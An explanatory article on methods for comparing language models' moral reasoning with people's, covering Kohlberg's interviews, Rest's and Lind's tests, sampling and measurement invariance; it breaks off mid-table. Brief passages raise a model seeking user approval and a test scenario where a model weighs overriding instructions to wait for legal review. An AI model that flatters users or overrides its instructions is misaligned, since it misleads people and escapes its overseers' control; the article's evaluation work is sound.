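# Comparing Moral Reasoning in Language Models and Humans with Interview-Style Scenarios

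## Moral interviews and how language models are given them

For about seventy years, psychologists have studied moral reasoning by telling people a short story and asking what the character should do, and why. These interview-style scenarios have no answer key. Researchers want the reasons people give, in their own words, when two things they care about conflict. More recently, researchers have started giving the same scenarios to language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and comparing their answers with people's.

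Even if a model's answer is as good as a person's, a lot else must be true before we can conclude that the model reasons about morality as well as a person does. Much of it concerns procedure, including who answered, which answers the researcher kept, how the question was worded and who graded the answers. Psychologists have argued over such details for decades in studies of people, and researchers have had to settle many of them again for models.

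### The Heinz dilemma

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg completed his doctoral thesis on moral thinking between the ages of 10 and 16 at the University of Chicago in 1958. He adapted the method of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who told children stories and asked them to judge the characters. Kohlberg's version became the Moral Judgment Interview, and its best-known story goes like this.

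A woman is dying, and her doctors know of one drug that might save her, a form of radium that a druggist in the same town has discovered. The druggist pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, tries to borrow from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to sell the drug for less or let him pay later. The druggist refuses, saying that he discovered the drug and is going to make money from it. So Heinz breaks into the laboratory and steals the drug. Should he have done that? Why, or why not?

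Kohlberg had little interest in the verdict, the yes or no answer itself. Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development* that the interviewer wants the reasoning behind it and so keeps asking questions. Did Heinz have a right to steal the drug? Was he violating the druggist's rights? What sentence should a judge give him? Centropa's classroom handout, *Kohlberg*, has a longer list. Does Heinz have a duty to steal? Does it matter whether he loves his wife? What if the one dying were a stranger, or a pet he loved? Stealing is against the law, but does that make it wrong?

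Several of these questions change only one feature of the story. Suppose a boy says that Heinz should steal the drug because a husband ought to save his wife. The interviewer then asks whether Heinz should steal it for a stranger. If the boy says that Heinz may let the stranger die, his reason had to do with marriage. If he says that the stranger's life counts just as much, his reason had to do with the value of life, though he may not have realized this until the interviewer asked.

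Georg Lind, a German psychologist who later designed a rival test, describes the rest of the routine in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (2021). The interviewer works through several dilemmas in which the character violates some moral principle whatever he does. The interviewer also challenges the respondent by asking which reasons could justify the opposite opinion. Someone then types up the recording, and the transcript goes to a trained scorer.

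### Scoring the reasons

The scorer places the answers in one of six stages, which Kohlberg grouped into three levels. The sample reasons below paraphrase those in Centropa's handout.

| Level | Stage: what settles the matter | Steal, because | Don't steal, because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | the drug is really worth only $200, and he offered to pay | he will go to prison |
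| Pre-conventional | 2. Self-interest | he will be happier with his wife alive | a cell would be worse than losing her |
| Conventional | 3. The approval of others | his wife expects it of a good husband | he is no criminal, and nobody can blame him after he tried everything legal |
| Conventional | 4. Law and social order | he can do it if he then takes his punishment and pays the druggist | the law forbids it |
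| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and rights | everyone has a right to life, whatever the law says | the discoverer has a right to fair payment |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal principle | saving a life outranks property | others may need the drug as badly, and their lives count equally |

Every row has a reason on each side, so a person's verdict alone doesn't show their stage. A McGill University teaching site gives the example of two adults who disagree. One says that Heinz had to let his wife die because stealing is illegal. The other says that he had to steal because the law punishes people who fail to help someone in danger. Both are at Stage 4 because they base their answers on the law.

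The opposite problem, when the same answer could fit different stages, is harder for a scorer. "Because it's against the law" might mean that Heinz will end up in jail (Stage 1) or that a society needs its laws (Stage 4). Without follow-up questions, the scorer may be unable to tell from the transcript which was meant.

In the early version of Kohlberg's scoring, according to Lind, the scorer read everything a person had said and decided which stage fitted best. Critics called this subjective and unreliable, so Kohlberg, Anne Colby and their colleagues revised it several times and eventually published a two-volume manual, *The measurement of moral judgment* (1987), which comes in three equivalent forms. Scorers using the manual split the answers into separate items and matched each one to a stage. If a low-stage remark formed part of a higher-stage idea, they credited the higher stage.

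Lind thinks this lost too much. He says the revised interview dropped the tough counter-arguments, and that item-by-item scoring hid the pattern Kohlberg had set out to find. Lind has a competing test to defend, but the trade-off he describes is real. A scorer who reads the whole transcript can see how the reasons fit together, but a second scorer may see something else. Rules for scoring each item separately make agreement easier but lose some of that context.

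### Rating reasons instead of giving them

Interviews are slow and need trained people to conduct and score them. In the 1970s James Rest, a psychologist with long ties to Kohlberg's group, designed a written alternative, the Defining Issues Test. Thoma (2023) notes that all the original stories came from Kohlberg's work and that Rest distilled the items from what people had said in Kohlberg's interviews. The stories include the Heinz dilemma, one about an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, and one about a doctor who might give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller.

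For each story, the respondent says whether the character should act, should not act, or "can't decide". The scores are based on the next step, in which the respondent reads twelve considerations, such as whether a community ought to uphold its laws, rates how important each one is to the decision, and ranks the top four. The classic measure, the P-score, is the share of those top-four choices that goes to considerations from Stages 5 and 6, or post-conventional reasoning. A newer index, N2, also accounts for how much lower the respondent rates self-interested considerations than post-conventional ones. Rest also included a few lofty-sounding but meaningless items to detect people who choose items for how they sound.

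Rating a consideration is easier than coming up with it. Someone who could never have put a Stage 5 argument into words may still recognise it as the important one when they read it. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which maintains the test, sees this as an advantage. Its *About the DIT* argues that people are poor at explaining their own thinking, and that much moral judgement rests on tacit knowledge they can't articulate. An interview would miss that knowledge. But picking well from a list of twelve doesn't show what a respondent would have thought of without the list. Kohlberg encouraged the project but also had doubts, and compared measuring moral judgement with a multiple-choice test to alchemy.

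### Lind's test and a worked example

Lind's Moral Competence Test, which dates from 1978, also uses ready-made arguments, but with a different aim. In *Moral competence and the democratic way of living*, Lind complains that most people approve of whatever arguments support their opinion and reject the rest. He wanted to measure how far a person can avoid doing this, an ability he calls moral competence. Others define the term differently.

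*A Psychoanalytically Informed Pilot Study of Moral Competence in German Young Adults* summarises the two stories as one about workplace vigilantism and one about physician-assisted dying. For each story, respondents first rate what the character did, from −3 (mostly wrong) to +3 (mostly right). They then rate six arguments for the act and six against it, from −4 (completely reject) to +4 (completely accept). Each set of six has one argument for each of Kohlberg's stages. Respondents rate 24 arguments in total.

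A single rating means little on its own. Lind (2017), in *From Donders’ Dilemma to Objective Internal Assessment*, imagines two people who both give +4 to the Stage 6 argument on the supporting side. One likes it because it supports her opinion, the other because it is a good argument. A researcher can tell them apart only by looking at how they rate the other arguments.

The C-score measures this as the share of the variation in a person's ratings that is associated with the quality of the arguments, on a scale from 0 to 100. The shortened version below has four arguments, two crude and two principled. All three respondents approve of what the doctor did.

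| Respondent | Crude, for | Principled, for | Crude, against | Principled, against | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +4 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| B | −3 | +4 | −4 | +3 | 98 |
| C | +1 | +4 | −4 | −1 | 26 |

Respondent C's four ratings average zero, so their total variation is the sum of their squares, which is 1 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 34. C's ratings average −1.5 for the crude arguments and +1.5 for the principled ones. Replacing each rating with the average for its quality gives a sum of squares of 4 × 2.25 = 9, or 26 percent of the total. The side each argument was on accounts for the other 74 percent. Ignoring signs, respondents A and B give the same four ratings, 3, 4, 4 and 3, but they end up at opposite ends of the scale because A rates arguments by side and B rates them by quality.

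Real people are more like C than B. Lind writes that average C-scores rarely go above 30. *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* points out that the score also ignores which side someone takes, so a firm opponent of the doctor can score as high as a supporter.

A respondent who consistently preferred the crude arguments would also get a high C-score, because the calculation counts sorting by quality in either direction. Lind would reply that people in fact prefer the higher stages, which he reports almost every study confirms. Random answers also produce a C-score above zero. With 24 ratings in six groups of four, a respondent who chose numbers at random would average 5/23 of the variation, a C-score of about 22, because small groups of random numbers have unequal averages. Lind treats 20 as the level above which people's own principles begin to show in their behaviour,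 but random answers average slightly more than that, so one C-score in the low twenties is weak evidence that the respondent weighed the arguments at all.

The shortest format does not ask for reasons. A researcher writes a vignette of a few sentences, say about a woman who breaks a promise to a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital, and asks how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 7. Vignettes take little effort to write, so a researcher can produce hundreds that differ in one detail, such as whether a harm is a means to the goal or a side effect. However, two people may give the same rating for unrelated reasons.

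### How a model takes an interview

The dominant way to test the morality of language models is now to adapt tests that psychologists made for people, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT Lab. Some of these tests need little change. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, for example, models rate considerations and then rank them, as people do. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a model taking a test.

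A language model continues a given text, called the prompt, by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picking one, adding it to the end and repeating. To interview a model about Heinz, a researcher puts the story and a question into the prompt and records the output. A chatbot's prompt usually also contains system instructions, which are placed ahead of the conversation and describe how the model should behave. The company behind a public chatbot writes these instructions, and users normally can't see them. A researcher who reaches the model through a programming interface can write different ones, and "answer in one sentence" or "you are a moral philosopher" will produce quite different transcripts from the same dilemma.

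Because the model picks words by chance, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Each answer is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model must answer yes or no about Heinz, and gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. At temperature 1, about 30 samples in 100 will be "no". At 0.5 about 16 will be, at 2 about 40, and at 0 none. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero and asks once will therefore learn the model's most probable answer, but not that "no" had a 30 percent probability. Some providers don't let users change the temperature, so researchers can only see how the answers vary by asking many times.

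The researcher also has to choose between one long prompt and a conversation. If all the Heinz questions arrive together, the model's prompt already includes the question about the stranger when it answers the first one, whereas people in Kohlberg's interview didn't know that question was coming. If the questions arrive one by one, each answer becomes part of the next prompt, and the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Similarly, a model that rates 24 arguments in one conversation has its earlier ratings in the prompt, unlike a model that rates each argument in a fresh conversation. This matters because the C-score depends on this kind of consistency. Probing is harder to set up, because a good interviewer reacts to what the respondent said. With hundreds of samples, a researcher will more likely write the follow-ups in advance or have another model ask them.

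Sometimes a model declines to discuss a theft or an overdose, lays out both sides without a verdict, or recommends a professional instead of answering. Rashid, Skelly and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT’s moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, gave Lind's test to two versions of ChatGPT and found that some responses referred to state laws where they had wanted a moral answer. When a response lacked either the rating or the explanation, they discarded it and generated a new one. This is practical, but it gives the model another attempt where a person would have left a blank.

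Training also shapes how models talk in an interview. In the first phase, a model learns only to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model given the Heinz story straight after this phase may continue with a student's essay, another exam question or a lecture on Kohlberg, since all of these follow the story somewhere on the internet. The model learns to answer questions in a later phase, called post-training. The developer trains it on examples of good replies and on ratings, by people or by other AI systems, so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. Raters tend to like polite, well-organised, careful answers, so models often grant that the case is difficult, go through the considerations on each side and arrive at a hedged conclusion in clean paragraphs. A fourteen-year-old talking into a tape recorder sounds very different, even when giving the same reason. Developers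 also train models in how to handle controversial subjects, so a balanced non-answer about euthanasia may result from the developer's policy.

### From scenario to score

The elicitation is the whole procedure for drawing out an answer, including the wording, system instructions, answer format and follow-ups. A typical study that compares models with people also involves decisions before and after the elicitation.

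1. Pick the scenarios.
   - Choice: Heinz, with decades of human answers and countless retellings in the text that models train on, or a new story that has neither?
2. Fix the questions.
   - Choice: open questions, ready-made considerations or a rating scale? Which follow-ups, and who asks them?
3. Get a human baseline, the set of human answers against which the model's will be compared.
   - Choice: students, a cross-section of adults, professional ethicists, or scores that somebody else published years ago?
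4. Set up the model.
   - Choice: which version, through which interface, with what system instructions and temperature?
5. Draw the samples.
   - Choice: how many, and do 50 samples count as 50 respondents or as one respondent asked 50 times?
6. Clean the transcripts and decide which go forward.
   - Choice: what happens to refusals and half-answers, and does the comparison use a typical answer or the best one?
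7. Grade them.
   - Choice: trained scorers with a manual, ordinary readers, or a model judge, meaning another language model that does the grading? Do the graders know which answers came from a machine?
8. Compare the grades and say what they mean.
   - Choice: averages or the whole spread, and what name to give the thing that was measured?

Rashid and colleagues had to make most of these choices. They used both of Lind's stories, with minor grammatical changes to some prompts, on the public ChatGPT website between May and July 2023. They ran the test 50 times on each version of ChatGPT, citing restricted access to the newer one as the reason for this number, and treated each run as a separate respondent in their statistics. They recruited no human group and instead compared the results with earlier studies of physicians in training. They calculated the scores arithmetically but still needed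 a table to turn them into verbal ratings. They rated any C-score from 10 to 29 "medium", whereas Friedrich, Hemmerling and colleagues (2017), who gave the same test to medical students in Munich, rated 10 to 19 "low" in *Principle-based structured case discussions*.

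## What moral competence is and what a fair comparison of it requires

A nurse asks a chatbot whether to tell a dying patient that the police have arrested his son. The chatbot replies that she shouldn't bring it up but shouldn't lie if he asks, because he has little time left and still has a right to honest answers. The reply gives a verdict and then reasons for it. If both are sensible, the chatbot has performed well. Its competence depends on whether the patient's short time and his right to honesty influenced the verdict, which the transcript can't show.

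*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* defines moral performance as producing morally appropriate answers, by whatever means, and moral competence as producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Julia Haas and ten co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities published the paper in *Nature* in February 2026. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that they wrote it because researchers had begun to credit models with moral expertise. Those researchers were responding to evidence that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to other people's, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics column. May thinks moral expertise takes more than plausible advice. He doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

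Lind uses "moral competence" to mean judging arguments by their quality instead of by the side they support. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but the paper measures written analysis. It tests whether respondents identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a coherent judgement and notice what information is missing. A model could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another.

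### Why good answers are weak evidence

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reasoning about a case or reproducing what people wrote about similar cases, and the transcripts can be identical. The much-retold Heinz dilemma is a poor test for this reason. Writing a new dilemma only partly helps, because a model can piece together an answer from similar questions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes this process, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval".

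Haas and colleagues want scenarios that are both new and misleading. In one of theirs, artificial insemination makes a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might object that this is incest, although such a case need not involve sex between relatives.

Moral multidimensionality is the difficulty that many considerations bear on a case at once and affect one another. Lying to a spouse, for example, is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret. Haas and colleagues therefore propose test questions in which a tester can vary details that matter morally and details that don't, in many combinations. A competent respondent's judgment of the lie should depend on whether it protects a surprise party, but not on the day of the week. The researchers also propose presenting each scenario in several wordings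 and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

The remaining obstacle is pluralism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a fact about models, which can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have no settled one. UAB Reporter emphasizes the users, whose norms vary across cultures and professions. Either way, if a model gives users in Riyadh and Rotterdam different advice about caring for an elderly parent, the tester has to work out whether it is unstable or has taken account of something relevant. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can settle this, and suggest a global effort to write separate evaluations for different cultures.

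All of this takes far more work than collecting good answers, but there is a practical reason to do it. A hospital can test a model on a few hundred transplant cases, and the model will then be used on others that nobody tested. If it was right about the first few hundred for the right reasons, it is more likely to be right about the rest.

### Errors in both directions

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. He was concerned with the opposite mistake, in which performance makes speakers look less able than they are. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. People lose their way in a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory.

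*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) shows how much this distinction has mattered in studies of babies and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. But when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating unsupported than at one at rest. The babies did expect objects to fall, but their poor hand control had hidden it. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their lack of speech.

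Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should meet the same standard, and collects three ways of doing this from research on image recognition. Each has a counterpart in a moral interview.

- Limit the machine as people are limited. Researchers made image classifiers look through a simulated retina, and found that the altered pictures that still fooled them could fool people too. An interviewer might hold a model to the 150 words that a person typically writes.
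- Limit people as the machine is limited. When people had to label meaningless patterns using only the machine's list of labels, they tended to agree with its odd choices. An interviewer might give people the bare text, with nobody to ask what a question means.
- Give each the version of the task that suits it. Psychologists who study reward offer water to rodents and stickers to children. An interviewer might let people talk aloud and let the model write out its reasoning first.

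The last of these is in tension with ordinary experimental caution. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends matching the two tests as closely as possible, down to the individual trials. Identical questions are easier to defend, but they may be harder for one group for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that AI researchers mostly guard against mistaking good performance for competence, as with a student who cheats, and overlook that a competent model can perform badly, like a knowledgeable student who panics. In one of their examples, people had outperformed language models on nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the questions. When another researcher added a few examples to the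 prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the case of a model that can't reply in the format a test requires but assigns the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

A moral interview can overstate or understate the moral competence of both models and humans. A model may recite a textbook answer to the Heinz dilemma, as may a person who has taken a course in developmental psychology. A model may decline to discuss euthanasia because its developer trained it to, and a fourteen-year-old may have sound moral sense but lack the words to express it. These errors can add up. If fluency raises the model's score five points above what its reasoning deserves, and shyness lowers the teenager's by five, their scores will differ by ten points even though they reason equally well.

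Evaluators may also be tempted to judge the model without comparing it to actual people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, a reader may mark a model down for overlooking the druggist's other customers without checking how many people mention them.

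### Four hard cases

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a definition of knowledge of word meanings that also helps explain what it takes for a moral answer to come about "because of" the right considerations. If people rely on certain properties to perform a task, then those properties determine their performance, and other properties make no difference. By analogy, a morally competent respondent's answers change when, and only when, morally relevant features change. This account is functional, so it leaves out what the respondent is made of, what it feels and whether it understands. Four imaginary respondents, none of whom seems fully competent, test it.

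A student who has memorised model answers to fifty ethics questions, including one about Heinz, can write an excellent essay when that question appears on the exam. On the functional account, he is clearly not morally competent, because he will write the same essay even if the examiner changes the story so that the druggist has promised to hand over the drug free the next morning.

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant said the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so Kilov and colleagues' one-sentence definition would count him as competent. To expose his motive, a tester has to guess it correctly and change what he responds to, for example by sending in a customer who is leaving town for good and never checks her change. With a language model, approval-seeking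 is a reasonable guess, given its post-training. A tester could present the same case as coming from a user who plainly hopes to hear yes, and then from one who hopes to hear no.

It is harder to judge the competence of a woman who phones a wise friend before answering any moral question. Her answers change with the relevant features because her friend notices them. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who relies on someone else's word can know that an act is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain the reason in one's own words and to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. On the functional account, the woman and her friend are competent together, so the tester has to take away the phone to assess her alone. A model that searches the web before it answers raises the same question of whether the outside source counts as part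 of the respondent.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described the hardest case. Programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Their machine looks up the conversation so far and plays back the next line. It would discuss Heinz, the stranger and the pet as intelligently as a person, and no change to the story would make it fail, because the programmers have already written the reply to the changed story. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it.

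If the functional account considers only questions and answers, it must count Block's lookup table as morally competent. Millière and Rathkopf say that a lookup table of sums isn't competent at addition because it can't handle a new sum, but Block's table contains every case by construction, so their objection doesn't apply. The account could add a requirement about how answers are produced, but then behaviour alone would no longer settle whether a system is competent. Another reply is that nobody could build the table. A story with 60 details, each either present or absent, has 2⁶⁰ versions, more than a billion billion, and no model could store an answer to each. A model that does well on a random selection of them must be using some general method. That method might pick out what matters morally, or it might rely on phrases that usually accompany it, and testers can try to distinguish the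 two.

A general method also doesn't have to resemble a human one. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's ability merely because it works differently, and point out that a machine with its own reliable way of adding can add. It could be disputed whether morality is like addition in this respect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stronger sense of moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models lack competence in that sense, and they wouldn't gain it by producing better transcripts.

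### Measuring competence from behaviour alone

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) turned the functional idea into four conditions that require almost no agreement about which answers are right. In one of the paper's stories, a model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. The model's instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill.

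- Verdict stability: rewording the story shouldn't change what the model does.
- Monotonicity: as the possible harm grows, from a contained breach to a poisoned wildlife reserve and school, the model may switch from waiting to acting but shouldn't go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: over repeated runs of the same version, it should mostly do the same thing.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and the rules allow it, the model should choose it.

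Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three stories, with 10,500 runs per model. No model met the conditions in all three stories, and rewording alone changed how often a model took the action in question by as much as 99 percentage points. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with a verdict that follows from the facts of the case. But a stable verdict doesn't necessarily follow from the facts, since a machine that never intervened would be stable, monotone and decisive, and only the Pareto condition would count against it. They therefore treat the conditions as minimum requirements. They also deliberately included no human baseline, so their results don't show how consistent people would be across the same five wordings.

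Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested a more basic property, whether moral choices are transitive. A respondent who thinks cruelty is worse than betrayal, and betrayal is worse than desecration, should also think cruelty is worse than desecration. If the choices aren't transitive, no ranking of wrongs could have produced them. Five models compared violations of seven moral principles, two at a time. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

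In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers that the model favoured fitted a single ranking. If coin tosses decided the answers, this would happen about once in 400 sets, because only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million ways to settle 21 pairs form a ranking. The models' choices therefore had some structure, but it was mostly weak. A model gave every favoured answer a probability of at least 90 percent in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

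A model can also produce a consistent ranking without moral reasoning. If the items in each pair come in a consistent order, a model that always picks the first will produce a perfect ranking, and reversing the order will reverse that ranking. This nearly happened with one of Grok's sets. Wasson and colleagues call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence. Their figures may also understate the models' competence, because they read each choice from the first piece of text the model would produce, before it could reason. They acknowledge this limit.

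### Knowing what is right and doing it

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes analytical from practical normative competence. Analytical normative competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and so to know which actions they support. Practical normative competence is the disposition to take those actions. Kant's shopkeeper could probably explain very well why it is wrong to cheat a child, which takes analytical competence, but he may lack practical competence. Someone who knows exactly what he owes his brother and doesn't pay has the first without the second. A kind neighbour who always does the decent thing but can't say why has practical competence without much analytical competence.

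Interview-style scenarios test analytical competence. Lazar says most of his own group's work does too, and he thinks recent models already have this competence for single cases described in text. He admits that it may not lead to practical competence, since people don't usually try to behave better by taking a doctorate in moral philosophy. He hopes understanding will matter more as AI agents meet situations for which nobody has written a rule.

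Lazar also proposes a way to interpret "appropriate", a word the definition of competence depends on. Because thoughtful people disagree about hard cases, he judges models by whether their answers are reasonable, rather than whether they reach the right verdict. A reasonable answer is well argued and within the range that a society of people with different values can accept. He concedes that this standard allows some unattractive views, such as a libertarian's belief that he owes other people nothing except to leave them alone. But it also allows a grader to give two opposite answers about Heinz the same mark, as Kohlberg's scorers did.

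### The inference and its premises

Suppose graders give a model's transcripts the same average mark as transcripts from a group of people. We would need six further premises to conclude that the model reasons about morality as well as a person does.

1. The respondents are comparable. A model's samples can fairly stand beside the answers of a group of different people.
2. The researchers selected the answers in comparable ways. They didn't set the model's best attempt against the average person's only one.
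3. The questions were equivalent. The wording, format and follow-ups gave neither side an advantage unrelated to moral reasoning.
4. The grading was unbiased. Transcripts with equally good reasoning got equal marks, whoever wrote them and however smoothly.
5. The score has the same meaning in both groups. A given mark indicates the same level of moral reasoning in a model as in a person.
6. The score bears on conduct. Respondents who score higher also tend to act better when they have something to do besides answer questions.

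Someone who claims only analytical competence for the model can drop premise 6 but still needs the other five. If one of those five fails, we can't tell from the comparison whether the model reasons better or worse than people.

### When equal respondents get unequal scores

Premise 5 is the least obvious. Psychologists call the condition behind it measurement invariance, and they usually explain it with an equation:

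score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, here the quality of someone's moral reasoning. The loading is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the score a respondent would get with none of the trait, and the error is chance variation, which averages out over many answers. Scores are comparable across two groups only if the intercept and the loading are the same in both.

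In a hypothetical interview, people have an intercept of 20 and a loading of 6. One model writes fluently and always mentions the standard considerations, which adds 15 points to its score however well it reasons, so its intercept is 35. A second model has an intercept of 50 and a loading of only 3, because its answers contain most of what the graders look for whether its reasoning is good or bad. Ignoring error, people and the two models would score as follows.

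| Trait | Person (20 + 6 × trait) | First model (35 + 6 × trait) | Second model (50 + 3 × trait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 47 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 8 | 68 | 83 | 74 |

All three respondents in the middle row reason equally well, but both models score 15 points higher than the person. A score of 65 therefore corresponds to a trait of 5 for either model and 7.5 for a person. Drawing a thousand more samples would reduce the sampling error but not the 15-point gap. The second model's advantage shrinks as the trait rises, so no fixed correction will work for it.

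This can happen even if the graders apply the same rule to everyone. Suppose they award a point for mentioning the druggist's rights. A teenager who mentions them has probably considered the druggist's side, whereas a model may mention them because its post-training rewarded answers that cover both sides. The point is therefore better evidence of moral reasoning in the teenager than in the model.

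A 15-point gap between the group averages could come from a higher level of the trait or a higher intercept, and the averages alone can't show which. To tell them apart, researchers need many questions and varied respondents. They first check whether the same questions correlate in both groups. For example, people who score high on one fairness question should also score high on the others, and so should models. Then they compare the loadings, and then the intercepts.

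Models have had problems at the first step. Wasson and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers to questionnaires about values and behaviour didn't group together as the theories behind the questionnaires predict. MINT Lab describes a related 2024 study in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two tests based on the same theory of moral values. In the first, respondents report how much they care about values such as fairness in general, and in the second, they judge particular acts. Within each test, the models were about as consistent as people. But stated values on the first test accounted for 17 to 38 percent of the variation in people's judgements on the second, compared with 1 to 10 percent for the models. Scores on the first test were therefore of very little use for predicting how these two models would judge a particular case, though they were some help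 in predicting how a person would.

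## Who is answering: one person, one model or a population

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether Heinz should steal the drug, then draws 100 samples from one model. The people had 100 different upbringings, whereas a single system produced all the model's answers, so the two sets should not be compared as if each came from 100 respondents.

The researcher first has to decide whether to compare the model with one interviewee, an average person, an expert, or the full range of people in some population. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) addresses a similar question about models that play a role. For example, a model told to answer as a 40-year-old woman from Ohio could be simulating one such woman, a blend of many, or the group.

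When the claim is that a model reasons about morality as well as a person does, the model is most comparable to a single interviewee. The researcher scores the model and each person on the same large set of scenarios, then compares their average scores. If the model outscores 70 of 100 people, it did better than most. Sampling more answers from the model makes its average more precise, as a longer interview would for a person, but doesn't add respondents.

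### One respondent asked many times

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares repeated sampling to a reading experiment. Someone who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one participant, and so is a model that answers 40 prompts in a session. Counting the model's answers as separate participants is what statisticians call pseudoreplication.

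Repeated samples are still useful for describing the model they came from, though not other models. If 70 of 100 sampled answers are that Heinz should steal, the model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt is probably between 61 and 79 percent. If 700 of 1,000 are, the range narrows to about 67 to 73 percent.

*Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, shows how much this can matter. In April 2025 they ran four models 15 times each and treated the 60 runs like human participants. Each run included three kinds of trade-off. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A "tragic" trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as workers' safety against pollution control. A "routine" trade-off involves no sacred value. In earlier research, people found tragic trade-offs hardest and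 taboo trade-offs easiest.

The models' difficulty ratings followed that human order in 24 of the 60 runs, or 40 percent. But 13 of those 24 runs came from GPT-4o, five each from DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2, and only one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replacing Claude with another model that behaved like GPT-4o would have raised the figure to 60 percent.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such data are worth:

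effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between models. The counts above give a ρ of about 0.38, so the 60 runs are equivalent to 60 / (1 + 14 × 0.38), or about 9.5, independent observations of language models in general. Even 1,000 runs of each model would be equivalent to fewer than 11. Four models allow only a rough estimate of ρ, but any sizeable value leads to the same conclusion.

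Adding models helps more than adding runs, but eight models from three companies still provide less information than eight independent respondents would. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models aren't independent of one another, because developers derive newer ones partly from older ones and can't easily keep machine-written text out of the training data. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongness of acts in short vignettes and found that models from the same company tended to cluster.

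*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) makes no statistical estimates about a population of models. The validity-guided workflow advises against such estimates when there are few models, and suggests generalising across scenarios instead. A researcher can randomly sample 200 dilemmas from a defined collection, but there aren't 200 unrelated language models to sample.

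A small human sample can also miss reasons that many people would give. Klein and Fassbender compared free-text answers from 8 models with those of 19 people. If one person in ten would mention a particular consideration, there is a 14 percent chance that none of 19 randomly chosen people will. A reason that appears only in the models' answers may therefore not be unique to models.

### The same average with a different spread

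Suppose ten people use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how acceptable it is to break a promise, and a researcher draws ten ratings from one model.

| Source | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 4 | 2.3 |
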